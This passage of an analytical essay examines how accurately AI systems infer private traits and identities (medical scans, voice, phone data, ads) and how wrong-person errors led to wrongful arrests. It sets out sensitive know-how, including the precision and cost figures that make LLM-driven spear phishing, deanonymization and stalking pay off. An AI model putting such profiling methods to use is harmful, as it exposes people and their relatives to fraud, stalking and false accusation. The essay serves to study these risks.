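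Drawing both groups from one Spanish region didn't solve the problem, as networks trained that way also failed elsewhere. Testing at a new hospital may not expose a shortcut either. The networks could detect a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at hospitals they had never seen, so if more men than women had COVID-19 in both places, a network could use sex as a clue and still pass the test. The networks had also learned a real sign of the disease. When DeGrave and colleagues used software to redraw negative X-rays so that they resembled positive ones, the software clouded the lungs, as COVID-19 does.

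Careful data collection seems to help. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes classifiers that were each built to detect only one kind of shortcut, such as image sharpness or contrast. They could separate positive from negative X-rays in COVIDx, a popular public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals.

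### Race from an X-ray

Neural networks can also predict a patient's race from X-rays, and confounds have not fully explained how. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, which radiologists generally consider impossible to see on a scan. The AUC was 0.91 to 0.99 on chest X-rays from hospitals that had not supplied the training data, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans, and 0.81 on mammograms.

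Gichoya and colleagues then tested the obvious explanations for how the networks recognised race. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and diagnoses reached at most 0.61. Age, sex, disease and body size together reached 0.65, while networks given the images scored above 0.95. Networks still recognised race after the researchers removed information about bone density, when all the images came from one machine or one hospital, and, in most cases, when given only a ninth of the image.

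Later work found at least one clue that these tests had not isolated. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) reports that technical settings, such as the position from which staff take the X-ray, contribute a great deal to race detection. Restricting a test to one hospital wouldn't remove that clue if staff there position patients differently. For heart ultrasound, *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that networks predicted age and sex accurately across institutions but did much worse on race, and it attributes any success on race to known confounds. Gichoya and colleagues' statement that proxies don't explain their result is therefore too strong, since they could rule out only the proxies they tried.

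If a scan reveals private information about a patient, why it does so hardly matters to them, provided that the clue also works on scans from other hospitals, as it did for chest X-rays. A hip-fracture detector that relies on which scanner was used would be much less useful to someone seeking private information, because the link between scanner and fracture may differ at another hospital.

A network that can learn race doesn't necessarily use it when diagnosing disease. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods* describes earlier work in which networks trained to diagnose a single disease encoded race about as strongly as a network trained on everyday photographs. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) predicted patients' race from three recent image models' internal representations of chest X-rays with an AUC of 0.68 to 0.78, well below what Gichoya and colleagues got by training networks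 to predict race. Sex was much easier to predict, with an AUC of 0.89 to 1.00.

### When the same people are in the training and test data

Voice recordings, typing patterns and movement data pose another problem because each participant usually supplies many samples. Suppose 22 people, half of them with Parkinson's disease, each make 100 voice recordings. If researchers split the recordings at random into training and test data, every voice will be in both. A classifier can then learn which voices belong to patients and label their test recordings correctly without learning anything about Parkinson's.

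In *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications*, Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2019) measured how much a classifier relies on recognising individuals. They shuffled the diagnoses among the participants at random, but gave all of one person's recordings the same label. The shuffled labels were unrelated to the disease, so a classifier that relied only on signs of Parkinson's should have an AUC of 0.5. In a group of 22 people from mPower, a smartphone study of Parkinson's, the classifier's AUC on the shuffled labels centred on 0.95. Its AUC was about the same with the true diagnoses, so it was recognising people and had learned little or nothing about the disease.

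The effect shrank as the number of people grew to 42 and then 240, since more voices are harder for a classifier to memorise. Results were better for a test in which participants tapped on the phone's screen. Its classifier also recognised individuals, but it scored clearly higher on the true diagnoses than on the false ones, so it had picked up some sign of the disease.

Researchers can avoid the problem by putting all of a person's recordings in either the training set or the test set. Chaibub Neto and colleagues cite a review of 62 diagnostic studies with repeated measurements, 28 of which had instead split the data by recording. The same flaw appeared when researchers tried splitting the data that way in *Identifying the signature of prospective motor control in children with autism*, a study of movement in autistic and non-autistic children. They trained classifiers to identify the child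 instead of the diagnosis, and the classifiers were right every time.

A model that fails as a test for Parkinson's may still be able to identify the speaker in a recording, at least among a few dozen known people, which is alarming for privacy.

Studies that track the same people's moods over weeks, through their phones or posts, are open to similar mistakes. In *Can We Assess Mental Health through Social Media and Smart Devices?*, Tsakalidis, Liakata and colleagues (2018) re-examined leading methods on several datasets. Under realistic conditions, the methods barely beat the most naive baselines.

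### Coughs and symptoms

*COVID-19 Artificial Intelligence Diagnosis Using Only Cough Recordings* (Laguarta, Hueto and Subirana, 2020) proposed that a cough recorded on a phone could reveal COVID-19, even in people without symptoms. The MIT researchers collected coughs from 5,320 people through a website and presented their system as a nearly free way to screen the public. By July 2022 there were 93 such papers, of which 44 reported an AUC or F1 score above 0.90.

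That count comes from Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), who ran a much larger test for the British government, reported in *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening*. They collected recordings from 67,842 people, 23,514 of whom had tested positive for COVID-19 in a laboratory. On a random split, their best classifier reached an AUC of 0.846, similar to the results in the earlier papers.

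The researchers suspected the classifier was detecting symptoms. Many participants had come through the national testing programme, where most people took a test because they felt ill. As a result, 96% of the infected participants had symptoms, compared with 27% of the others. Asking "Do you have any symptoms?" would have given an AUC of 0.85 among these participants, almost exactly the classifier's score.

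Coppock and colleagues then matched the infected and uninfected people in the test set by age, gender and symptoms, which left 907 of each. The classifier's AUC fell to 0.619. Also training it on matched data raised the AUC only to 0.635, and the researchers attribute some of the remaining predictive performance to unmeasured confounds.

Coppock and colleagues argue that matching on symptoms is fair even though COVID-19 causes coughs, because people can report a cough themselves and a recording is worth analysing only if it adds something. On a test set with a more realistic mix of people, a program given only each person's symptoms, age and gender scored 0.757, beating the audio classifier. Combining the two raised the score slightly, to 0.787.

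The way participants joined the study also made symptoms look more informative than they are. About 66% of participants with symptoms were infected, whereas only about 6% of people with symptoms would be infected in an illustrative population that Coppock and colleagues describe, where 2% of people have the virus. A classifier that mostly detects symptoms would likewise be less precise in that population.

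A recording may still reveal that someone is ill. Someone who has a stranger's voice message can't ask the sender to fill in a questionnaire, but the classifier seems to pick up much of what the answers would have shown. However, it is poor at telling COVID-19 from another illness with the same symptoms.

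## Inferences that land on the wrong person

A cancer clinic appointment in someone's calendar may be for their mother. A system that concludes from it that the phone's owner has cancer makes a wrong-person error, an inference that is true of someone other than the person profiled. Most of the tests described so far could not contain many such errors. Staab and colleagues treated each Reddit account as one writer, and the British cough study asked people to record themselves. Companies that build profiles from phones, browsers and photo albums have no guarantee that all the data is about the person profiled, and neither do police who request the records.

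### From a search to a name

Suppose a company wants to find people who are expecting a baby and has a record of searches for prenatal vitamins. It links the searches to a browser on a particular device, the device to an account or advertising profile, and the account to the name of whoever opened it. Then it concludes that this person is pregnant. If each of these four steps is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, the conclusion is right about 81% of the time.

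Inferences can land on the wrong person for ordinary reasons. Partners share a laptop, and children look for toys on their parents' computers. A family may use one shopping account in one person's name. Someone gives an old phone to a relative without signing out. Photo albums contain pictures of other people's children and houses. Data about the right person can also be out of date, since few people clear their calendars when they leave a job.

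If the data contain nothing about the person, a profiler can still fall back on the average for their neighbourhood.

### Five guesses from a phone

The study of the phone app Priva-See is useful for finding these errors because its participants could say whether the data were about them. Radway and colleagues recruited 465 American adults through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. Participants installed the app on their own phones and gave it access to their location, calendar, at least 30 contacts and at least ten photos. About half of the eligible people declined to take part.

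The app chose ten photos likely to be revealing. It favoured screenshots, favourites, photos in albums with names containing words like "private" or "secret", and photos with stored coordinates. It took the most common coordinates to be the owner's home and the most distant to be holidays or other notable events. Llama 3.3 70B then drafted inferences from the calendar, contacts and location, and Llama 3.2 Vision 90B drafted them from the photos. A final pass picked five of these inferences to show the participant.

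Participants rated 48.8% of the inferences accurate, 17.8% extremely inaccurate, and the rest in between. The app's inferences were most often rated accurate when its stated reasons mentioned area codes (62.3%) or calendar entries and reminders (59.3%). Participants also explained what was wrong, and Radway and colleagues grouped the explanations. The table lists the most common groups and some rarer ones that involve other people or places.

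| What went wrong | Share of errors | One participant's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong income | 33.3% | Their income was closer to middle class |
| Wrong date or time | 18.7% | They used to be involved but no longer were |
| Wrong person | 11.9% | Their husband had a fairly high income, but they did not |
| Incorrect fact used | 10.3% | The address was in the city, not the suburbs |
| Wrong age, race, sex or similar | 8.6% | They were 22, just below the stated age range |
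| Community average applied to a resident | 4.9% | The region was Democratic, but they were not |
| Wrong relationship between people | 4.5% | They had received the message, not written it |
| Current location taken for home | 3.4% | They were at a doctor's office |

The shares in the full list add up to about 120%, so some errors evidently fell into more than one group. Radway and colleagues also pooled errors in the inferences with errors in the model's stated reasoning. The shares therefore show which mistakes were common, but not how many of the 2,325 inferences each one affected.

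In one case the app found photos on a participant's phone of someone standing next to a horse, and inferred that the participant had a personal connection to a horse, perhaps as its owner or a frequent rider. The person in the photos was the participant's daughter. A better vision model might not have avoided this error, because the app had not misread the photos. It had to identify which face was the participant's, and ten photos may not be enough to do that.

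Radway and colleagues call such errors "accurate-adjacent" and point out that advertisers can still use them. A shop that sells riding boots loses little by advertising to the parent, but the inference would be useless to someone trying to find out what the parent does at weekends.

The 11.9% probably understates how often the data concerned someone else. In 23.9% of the inferences, the app wrote that something was true of the user "or someone close to them". With that wording, the horse inference would have been correct and not counted as a wrong-person error. The wording also makes a statement much easier to confirm. If 5% of people have a condition, cases are independent and everyone counts ten others as close, "you or someone close to you has it" is true of about 43% of people.

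### What the neighbours earn

Financial status made up 17.4% of the inferences, but wrong income made up a third of the errors, so the app seems to have been unusually bad at inferring income. According to Radway and colleagues, one reason is that the app could infer that a user had a high income because they lived in an area where the average was high. Of their participants, 28.7% earned less than $25,000 a year, compared with the 8.2% they report for the country, so area averages would overestimate many participants' incomes. Such averages might do better on a more typical sample.

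Area averages also produced some of the accurate inferences. The app told one person that they belonged to the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints and another that they were probably of Hispanic or Latino descent. The reason it gave in both cases was that many people in the area shared the attribute. Both participants rated the inference accurate, so guesses the app could have made about anyone in the area helped to raise its score.

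Wrong inferences also bother people. Participants were comfortable with accurate inferences 66% of the time but with extremely inaccurate ones only 27% of the time. One self-described "so broke" participant did not want a burglar or the tax authorities to think they were rich, although others rather liked the mistake. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026), 18 regular ChatGPT users saw 215 inferences from their own chats. They were more often curious than distressed, but most found at least one inference uncomfortable, either because it misrepresented them or it was correct and they wanted it hidden.

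### Whether 48.8% is a lower bound

Radway and colleagues describe their accuracy figures as lower bounds on what real companies could achieve. They had eight graphics processors, limited computing to about three minutes per person, and used general models without further training. Meta has tens of thousands of processors and can spend longer analysing each user's data. Language models have also improved a great deal since the Llama versions they used. A company with the same access to a phone could very probably infer more facts than Priva-See did, and get more of them right.

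That argument is about how much a company could find out, whereas the 48.8% is the precision of statements the system chose to make. An advertiser who wants to know every user's income can't skip the people whose income is unclear, and the app was wrong about income more often than anything else. The drafts that the final pass rejected would presumably have scored lower. A system that had to say "you" instead of "you or someone close to you" would also have scored lower.

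Facebook and Instagram request all four kinds of data that Priva-See used, but users can refuse, and the participants were already reluctant to share their contacts with a social media app before the study began. A thousand photos show more friends and relatives who could be mistaken for the phone's owner than ten do, but they also make it easier to tell who the owner is. So the study gives a fair lower bound on what somebody could learn from a phone with these permissions, but not on the accuracy of any particular commercial profile.

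### What data brokers got right

Radway and colleagues compare their 48.8% with 24.4% for data brokers, companies that collect and sell information about consumers. The broker figure comes from Neumann, Tucker and Whitfield's *How Effective Is Third-Party Consumer Profiling And Audience Delivery* (2019). In late 2016, Neumann and colleagues matched brokers' records of web browsers, tracked with files called cookies, to members of a survey panel who had stated their own age, sex and interests. They measured the precision of each label, for example the share of browsers a broker had labelled "male" that belonged to men.

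| Label | Average precision | Share of the population |
|---|---|---|
| Man aged 25–54 | 24.4% | 26.5% |
| Man | 42.3% | 50% |
| Aged 18–24 | 10.7% | 10% |
| Aged 25–34 | 25.7% | 18% |
| Aged 35–44 | 32.0% | 18% |
| Interested in travel | 72.8% | 56% |
| Interested in fitness | 82.1% | 48% |
| Interested in sports | 87.4% | 67% |

The 24.4% is therefore the result for a single label, and it is no better than choosing internet users at random. This may be slightly unfair to the brokers, because for most of the comparisons Neumann and colleagues could check only men aged 25 to 44. These men make up about 18% of users by the table's age figures, and the brokers did a little better than that.

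If Radway and colleagues had chosen interest in sports instead, the brokers would have scored higher, 87% to 49%. That comparison would be just as misleading, because two-thirds of people are interested in sports. A fair test would compare Priva-See and the brokers on the same attributes of the same people, and report how far each beat the base rate. Brokers' labels also work better in combination with other tools. When Neumann and colleagues ran an advertising campaign through six automated buying platforms, 59% of the ads reached men aged 25 to 54, although the figure for the worst platform was only 40%.

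*Data Deserts and Black Boxes* (Neumann, Tucker and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up covering 15 brokers and five field tests, examined who gets an accurate profile. According to a summary by co-author Sapiezynski (2024), people with higher incomes or in affluent areas were more likely to have a profile and more likely to have an accurate one. Household arrangements often affected accuracy too. An average over all consumers would therefore overstate how well brokers know poorer people.

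### How sharing lowers precision

A test in which every participant uses their own device can't show what happens when devices change hands. Let *a* be the share of inferences that are right about whoever produced the data. Let *q* be the share of profiles in which that was someone other than the named owner, and *r* the chance that the inference is true of the owner anyway. The share of inferences that are right about the named owner is then

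(1 − q)a + qr.

The table assumes that the test found 90% precision and that somebody else produced the data in 20% of real profiles. Both numbers are only illustrations.

| Inference | Chance it fits the owner when someone else produced the data | Precision for the named owner |
|---|---|---|
| Home city, for people who live together | 90% | 90% |
| A condition that 1% of people have | about 1% | 72% |
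| Sex, where the other user is a partner of the opposite sex | 10% | 74% |

Sharing reduces the accuracy of inferences most for facts that distinguish members of a household, which are often the sensitive ones, and not at all for facts the members have in common.

Neumann and colleagues report what looks like an example. In households without children, 51.4% of the panel members whom brokers had labelled as men were men, but in households with children only 37.2% were. They assume that larger households share devices more, which could explain the gap. The formula makes that explanation doubtful, because a guess that is right about half the time can't get much worse by landing on a person of the opposite sex. If the label were right about the actual user 51.4% of the time, and that user were always of the opposite sex to the panel member, it would still be right about the panel member 48.6%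 of the time.

Childless couples share devices too, so the brokers may have been better than 51.4% at judging the actual user. But to reach 37.2% through sharing alone, they would have to be right about 63% of the users, and the user would have to be of the opposite sex to the panel member every time. A simpler explanation is that the parents who joined the panel were mostly mothers. Neither explanation accounts for the scores of the most accurate broker, which were 61.7% in households without children and 61.1% in those with them. The study did not measure how often people shared devices, so the gap between households with and without children is weak evidence about how common sharing is.

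### Profiles read back from the ads

Advertising platforms choose ads partly by guessing who will see them, so anyone who sees a person's ads can try to infer that person's attributes from them. Chen, Tag and colleagues (2026) tried this in *When Ads Become Profiles*, using about 435,000 Facebook ads seen by 891 Australian volunteers between 2021 and 2023. A browser plugin had recorded the ads, and the volunteers had filled in a questionnaire about themselves. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash described each ad, summarised each browsing session, and then guessed the person's attributes from the summaries.

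Using a person's whole history, Gemini got their sex right 74.9% of the time. Chen and colleagues compare this with 36.5% for always guessing the more common sex in the Australian census. That baseline is far too low, because it implies that most of the volunteers were the other sex, and always guessing that sex would have been right 63.5% of the time. The gain is therefore about 11 percentage points instead of 38. From a single session, Gemini was right 59% of the time, which may be no better than always guessing the more common sex among the volunteers.

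Gemini picked the correct age band out of seven for 41% of people, twice the census baseline, and its average error was less than one band. It found the right party preference for 40%, against a baseline of 3%, but that low baseline mainly shows how little the volunteers resembled the electorate. It scored 9% on income, the same as the baseline. Priva-See and the models that judged strangers' rooms also did poorly on income.

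An attacker could collect the same ads with a harmless-looking browser extension, such as a coupon finder. Without the questionnaire, the attacker would not know whether one person or a whole family used the browser. Each person's clicks influence which ads appear later, so the ads shown to a shared account would reflect a mixture of several people's traits.

### A murder charge from an old phone

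Shortly after midnight on 14 March 2018, someone in a white Honda shot and killed Joseph Knight outside his apartment in Avondale, Arizona. Surveillance video showed the car but not clearly enough to read the licence plate. Police obtained a warrant requiring Google to list devices that had passed through the same places as the car, and Google returned four accounts.

According to ABC15's *Suspect in Avondale homicide from March arrested*, the movements of one device closely matched the car's. A further warrant gave police the account holder's name, Jorge Molina, and his address, about two miles from the scene. Molina owned a white Honda, and someone using his account had searched for "shooting in Avondale" that night. In December, officers arrested him at work and told him they knew "one hundred percent, without a doubt" that his phone had been at the scene, according to the police report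 quoted in Phoenix New Times' *Avondale Man Sues After Google Data Leads to Wrongful Arrest for Murder*.

Text messages and an Uber receipt placed Molina at home at about 12:11, when his friend got into her ride, a minute before the shooting two miles away. According to Molina's lawsuit, police then found that his stepfather had been using one of Molina's old phones, which was still signed in to Molina's accounts. A detective recommended releasing Molina the day after his arrest, but he spent six days in jail. Prosecutors never charged him.

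FOX 10 Phoenix's *Suspect released in Joe Knight murder case; Avondale PD investigation continues* quotes a police officer defending the arrest, saying the location data, search history and other information together had given police probable cause. ABC15's *Valley man suing Avondale police for false arrest* later reported that police believed they had probable cause to arrest the stepfather instead.

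Most of the inferences seem to have been correct. If the lawsuit is right, the phone was near the scene, and the account on it was Molina's. The mistake was to assume that Molina was carrying the phone. The Honda appeared to confirm the match independently, but his stepfather also drove that car, so a single fact about the household explains both clues. Two independent clues that each mislead one time in 20 would both mislead one time in 400, but if they have the same cause, both can mislead close to one time in 20.

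The records contained signs that police had the wrong man. On another date, Google's data had placed Molina at a retirement community in Scottsdale at the moment his debit card was used across town. According to the lawsuit, police knew months before the arrest that the data often showed him in two places at once. By October they also had a record of police impounding the Honda after the stepfather drove it without a licence. Molina lost his job, and a search for his name brought up the murder accusation. He sued the city for $1.5 million.

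### A farm that stood for a country

In Kansas, the error came from matching a network address to a place. MaxMind, a Massachusetts company, sells a database that estimates where internet connections are from their IP addresses, the numbers that identify them on the network. When the company could tell only that an address was in the United States, the database returned coordinates near the centre of the country, which happened to fall in the front yard of a rented farmhouse. The Week's *How an internet mapping glitch turned this Kansas farm into digital hell* places the farm in Potwin, a mile from the nearest neighbour.

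By 2016 the database assigned more than 600 million addresses to the farm. Splinter's *Kansas couple who live in a 'digital hell' sue mapping company MaxMind*, by the reporter who traced the problem with a security researcher, says two sheriff's deputies came looking for a stolen truck the week James and Theresa Arnold moved in with their sons in May 2011. Over the next five years, officers came looking for runaway children, missing people and evidence of computer fraud. Strangers accused the family of stealing identities and bitcoin, and somebody left a broken toilet in the driveway. The couple sued, and Courthouse News' *Reporter Rescues Couple From Digital Hell* reports their claim that the default had been in place for 14 years.

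MaxMind's co-founder said it had not occurred to the company that people would use the database to find a particular household. The database correctly placed these connections in the United States, but it gave their location in a form that looked like a street address. Checking how many other connections had the same coordinates would have shown that a match was almost worthless as evidence about the family. MaxMind moved the default point into a nearby lake.

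Models that locate photographs can mislead in the same way when they recognise only a country or city but answer with exact coordinates.

### Whom the error exposes

The Kansas error harmed the Arnolds without revealing anything true about them. Often, though, an inference about a phone's owner is wrong because it accurately describes someone else, who may never have agreed to share anything.

Priva-See inferred that one participant's sister-in-law was pregnant from a calendar entry that contained a name and the word "Ultrasound". It worked out from another calendar that a family member was being treated for cancer. It inferred from a contact at a paediatric genetics clinic that the user or someone close to them had a child with a genetic condition. The participants had read a privacy policy and installed the app, but the relatives had not. Radway and colleagues found that 9.6% of the inferences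 involved family members or relationships, and 2.2% involved children.

How much this exposes the relative depends on whether anyone can identify them. The calendar entry gave the sister-in-law's name, and a company that also holds the contact list might have her number. "Someone close to you" names nobody, but it can be nearly as revealing in a household of two, because if the user says the inference isn't about them, it must be about their partner. An inference from a neighbourhood average exposes no particular relative, because it never contained information about one.

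Relatives can also share the consequences. *Privacy Poverty and Big Data*, a law article that draws on a national telephone survey of American adults, describes "networked privacy" harms, in which people answer for the behaviour of others in their networks as well as their own. It argues that these harms may fall especially hard on the poor. The person held responsible may have done very little. Molina had only left an account signed in on a phone he no longer used.

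## How much accuracy each misuse needs

Whether an unreliable system is worth using depends on what a right guess is worth to the user, what each guess costs, and what the user loses by acting on a wrong one. An advertiser would have lost a fraction of a cent from the kind of error that put Jorge Molina in jail.

### The expected gain from a guess

Let *p* be the system's precision, *V* the value of a right guess, *c* the cost of making a guess and *m* the cost of acting on a wrong one. The average gain per guess is

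pV − c − (1 − p)m,

which is positive when *p* is greater than (c + m) / (V + m). If a miss costs nothing, the break-even precision is c / V, so someone whose guesses become ten times cheaper can accept a tenth of the precision.

Phishing means tricking people into clicking a link or giving up a password. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) sent test emails to 101 people connected to universities. Of those who got an ordinary spam message, 12% clicked the link. For another group, an AI tool looked up each person and wrote to them about their own work, and 54% clicked. The researchers estimated the value of a click using industry and marketing figures of $136 per successful fraud and one success per 43 clicks. On those figures, the extra clicks are worth about $1.35 per email, while the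 tool's computing cost about four cents.

If an email based on a wrong profile does no worse than spam, the tool covers its computing costs when about 3% of its profiles are right. At the lowest success rate the researchers considered, it needs about 12%. Their tool had full and correct information on 88% of people and described the wrong person in 4% of cases, so it was far more accurate than either threshold requires.

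The detailed profiles may not have been necessary. For another group, human experts wrote a single email about a research project open to students of any subject, and it also got 54%. Knowing that these people were at a university apparently worked as well as researching each of them. However, with about 25 people per group, the percentages could easily be off by 20 points. Heiding and colleagues doubt that one email would do as well with a more varied audience.

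A stalker wants one particular person, so a system that finds 9% of people with near-certainty will probably be no help. A short list of candidates helps more, because the stalker can check it in private and loses little time on each wrong entry. In the test on Reddit histories split into two halves, Lermen and colleagues found that the right match was among the 15 most similar of 10,000 candidates for about 80% of users, before a language model had reasoned about any of them. A stalker could read 15 accounts in an evening. The figure would be lower for a careful person's second account, which would be harder to match.

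Advertisers gain or lose little on each ad. Suppose an ad costs half a cent to show, a label marking someone as a member of the target group costs a twentieth of a cent, and each member who sees the ad brings in two cents on average. The label then has to be right 28% of the time for the advertiser to break even. But if 30% of all people belong to the group, the advertiser would profit without a label, so a label is worth buying only if it is clearly more accurate than 30%. The data brokers' label for men aged 25 to 54 was worth nothing because it was no better than chance.

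The accuracy police need depends on what officers do with a name. Checking whether someone was in town that day takes a few hours, so it is worth doing even if most names are wrong. An arrest based on a wrong name mostly harms the person arrested. If a wrongful arrest is ten times as bad as a rightful one is good, precision (the share of names that are right) has to exceed 91% for arrests to do more good than harm. If it is a hundred times as bad, precision has to exceed 99%.

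| Use | A right guess is worth | A guess costs | A wrong guess costs | Precision needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing email based on a profile | $1.35 | $0.04 | nothing | 3% |
| Stalker visiting a possible address | 100 hours | almost nothing | 2 hours | 2% |
| Targeted advertisement | 1.5 cents | 0.05 cents | 0.5 cents | 28% |
| Police checking a lead | 100 hours | almost nothing | 5 hours | 5% |
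| Police arresting on a match alone | 1 unit | almost nothing | 10 units | 91% |

Only the phishing row is based on an experiment. The other numbers are illustrative, and someone else might reasonably choose different ones. Even so, advertising, the least harmful use in the table, needs far more precision than stalking, so precision too low for advertising could be enough for a stalker to endanger someone.

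The calculation for police also assumes that officers count the harm to an innocent person. A department that counts only its own staff time will act on much weaker evidence.

### What a guess costs

The best-known cost figures come from Staab and colleagues, who reported that GPT-4 profiled Reddit users 240 times as fast as people did, at a hundredth of the cost. Human labelling took 112 hours, which at $20 an hour is about $2,250, or a little over $4 per profile. GPT-4 took 27.5 minutes and cost about $20, or four cents per profile.

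The saving in money fairly compares the cost of reading. The saving in time compares one person with eight GPT-4 requests running at once, and eight people working in parallel would have cut the gap to about 30-fold. Both figures leave out collecting the comments, picking suitable users and checking the answers. Checking would take a person about as long whether GPT-4 or another person made the guess.

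Lermen and colleagues paid $1 to $4 per profile to run their web-searching agent, and under $2,000 for all their experiments with it. Each correct name cost more when people were harder to find. The agent correctly named two-thirds of the Hacker News users, at about $1.50 to $6 each, but only a quarter of the people who had posted their LinkedIn pages for career advice, at $4 to $16 each. At the same price per profile, the few matches that Wen and Li verified among the Anthropic interviews would have cost $29 to $116 each. These figures exclude the time spent checking names.

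A later figure is lower, but for an easier task. *Social-HUMINT* (Casoria and Romano, 2026) describes a system that starts with a person's name, reads their LinkedIn and Facebook pages, and infers things like their interests and preferred way of communicating. It cost 14 to 18 cents per person in model fees and took about eight and a half minutes. The 14 participants rated the inferences 4.73 out of 5 on average, but nobody rated a stranger's profile for comparison, and some of the inferences, such as a person's main skills, are easy to get right from a LinkedIn page. In a harder test, the system predicted which of four approaches a participant would find most appealing, and was right about 52% of the time, compared with 25% for a random choice.

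*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) puts the cost of writing each email at 0.2 to 0.4 cents, excluding research on the recipient. Building the system costs more. Heiding and colleagues estimate that it takes about 260 hours of work, worth roughly $16,000, and calculate that a phisher with Russian labour costs would need about 10,000 targets to recover the expense at the middle success rate and 54,000 at the lowest. They left out the time it takes to turn a click into money, so the true numbers are probably higher.

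### Whether a cheap, unreliable guess is a threat

Staab and colleagues and Lermen and colleagues both attribute the danger mainly to low cost. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument about hacking in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*. They calculate an attack's value as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of developing it. Programs with few users have been fairly safe because an attacker could not recover that cost, and cheaper attacks would remove that protection. On this view modest precision is enough, since an attacker can discard wrong results. Privacy International adds that tools that locate photographs may discourage people from speaking out or gathering, which could happen even if the tools worked badly.

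Sceptics can reply that the threat claims assume a precision nobody has shown on ordinary people. The Hacker News users in Lermen and colleagues' tests weren't hiding. Casoria and Romano tested 14 people with public profiles, and Heiding and colleagues tested people who had signed up for a study.

Searching a large population is also expensive when true matches are rare. With one true match per 10,000 people, 9% recall and one wrong name per 5,000 people, a system would have to search for about 111,000 people to make one correct match, and would also return about 22 wrong names. At a cent per search, that costs about $1,100. Checking all 23 names, at an hour each and $20 an hour, adds $460. Few scammers would pay that much for one victim, though a government looking for its critics might.

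I think the two sides mostly disagree about different attackers.

A phisher soon learns who replied, and a stalker recognises the victim at the door, so both can tolerate low precision. An employer trying to identify who wrote an anonymous complaint usually can't check the system's answer, because the writer and anyone wrongly suspected will both deny it. Sceptics are right that low precision makes the system useless to that employer, but the employer may still use it against the wrong person.

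### When people act on a wrong match

Face recognition, an older technology, provides the best record of what happens then. It compares a picture with a database of named photographs and returns the people who look most like the one pictured. *More than a dozen wrongful arrests*, by Yu and Wessler, lists 14 people whom American police wrongly arrested after such a match. Yu and Wessler are lawyers at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represents some of those people. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counted at least nine cases up to March 2026. These counts don't give an error rate, because they leave out the searches that led to the right person.

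One of the 14 is Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma who had never been to Maryland. After somebody impersonated bank customers in Maryland, a bank investigator sent a camera image to an email list of police and private investigators. Someone on the list ran it through face recognition and replied with Williams's name. The investigator told police in one county that the name came from face recognition, but told police in two others only that the suspect had been "recognized" as Williams. Detectives compared the photographs, thought they looked similar and obtained warrants. She spent six months in jail, although her social media posts from the time of the crimes showed locations in Oklahoma.

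The detectives' comparison added little evidence, because the software had picked Williams for looking like the suspect. Photo line-ups have the same weakness, since a witness who sees the software's choice among people who look less like the culprit will tend to pick it. Yu and Wessler say this contributed to at least seven of the wrongful arrests.

Police can also trust a match over good evidence. According to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*, a man told police he had been more than 300 miles from the crime, but they rejected his alibi because of the match. *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* (McConvey, 2026) reports a suit by a woman who spent six months in jail and says North Dakota police had no evidence besides the match.

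Courts can hold the police partly responsible for a wrong match. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky refused to dismiss a suit against a detective over an arrest for cheque fraud. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) quotes the judge as saying the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". That standard requires independent evidence but sets no minimum accuracy, which seems sensible because people rarely know a system's precision in real cases.

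Errors also cause harm outside the justice system. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to look for shoplifters between 2012 and 2020, and staff acting on false matches confronted customers, threw some out and searched an 11-year-old girl. Amateur investigators make similar mistakes without any software. After the Boston Marathon bombing in 2013, Reddit users comparing photographs wrongly named a missing student, Sunil Tripathi, as a suspect, and strangers harassed his family. Cheap identification tools would let more people make such accusations.

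A wrong trait can be as damaging as a wrong name. At the worldwide rate of depression, about 12% of the people flagged by the diary-based depression detector would have depression. An insurer that expected to lose $5,000 on each customer with depression and earn $300 on each of the others would still gain by rejecting everyone flagged, because it would break even if only about 6% of them had depression. About 88% of the people it rejected would not have depression. The dollar figures are invented, but any decision-maker who fears missing a case much more than wrongly flagging someone has the same incentive.

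### Photo-location tools in use

Graylark makes the photo-location tool Raven, which was called GeoSpy until April 2026. *Спрятаться не выйдет даже в туалете* (Antipov, 2026), an article on the Russian security site SecurityLab, reports that Graylark now offers a feature that compares a picture of a room with property photographs from a chosen city and returns a ranked list of possible addresses. Graylark warns that the similarity score beside each address is not a probability and that a person must check the results.

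The Los Angeles police and the Miami-Dade sheriff's office bought access, and Graylark trained a separate model for Miami-Dade. A spokesperson for the sheriff's office said it had used the tool in a small number of cases, mostly as an experiment, with no significant breakthroughs or arrests. Graylark's demonstrations look much better, matching rooms to listings on the rental sites Airbnb and Vrbo and the property site Zillow. But the company chose what to show, and a home that has never been advertised may not be in the database. The company's head also said that a test on Zillow pictures gave the right city about nine times in ten, but a city is much less precise than an address.

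Almost anyone could once use GeoSpy, but Graylark restricted access after reports that people in its user community had asked for help stalking women. Those reports show that people wanted to misuse the tool, but not how often it found anyone. A ranked list of addresses would still be useful to a stalker, for the same reason it is useful to a detective.

Criminals and governments also profile people through social media. Casoria and Romano list eight campaigns, including one in which North Korean hackers posed as recruiters to reach software developers. Most of these campaigns relied on job titles and contacts that the targets had published, so they are evidence that profiles are valuable to attackers, but they provide little evidence of how accurately hidden traits can be inferred.

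### How often models refuse

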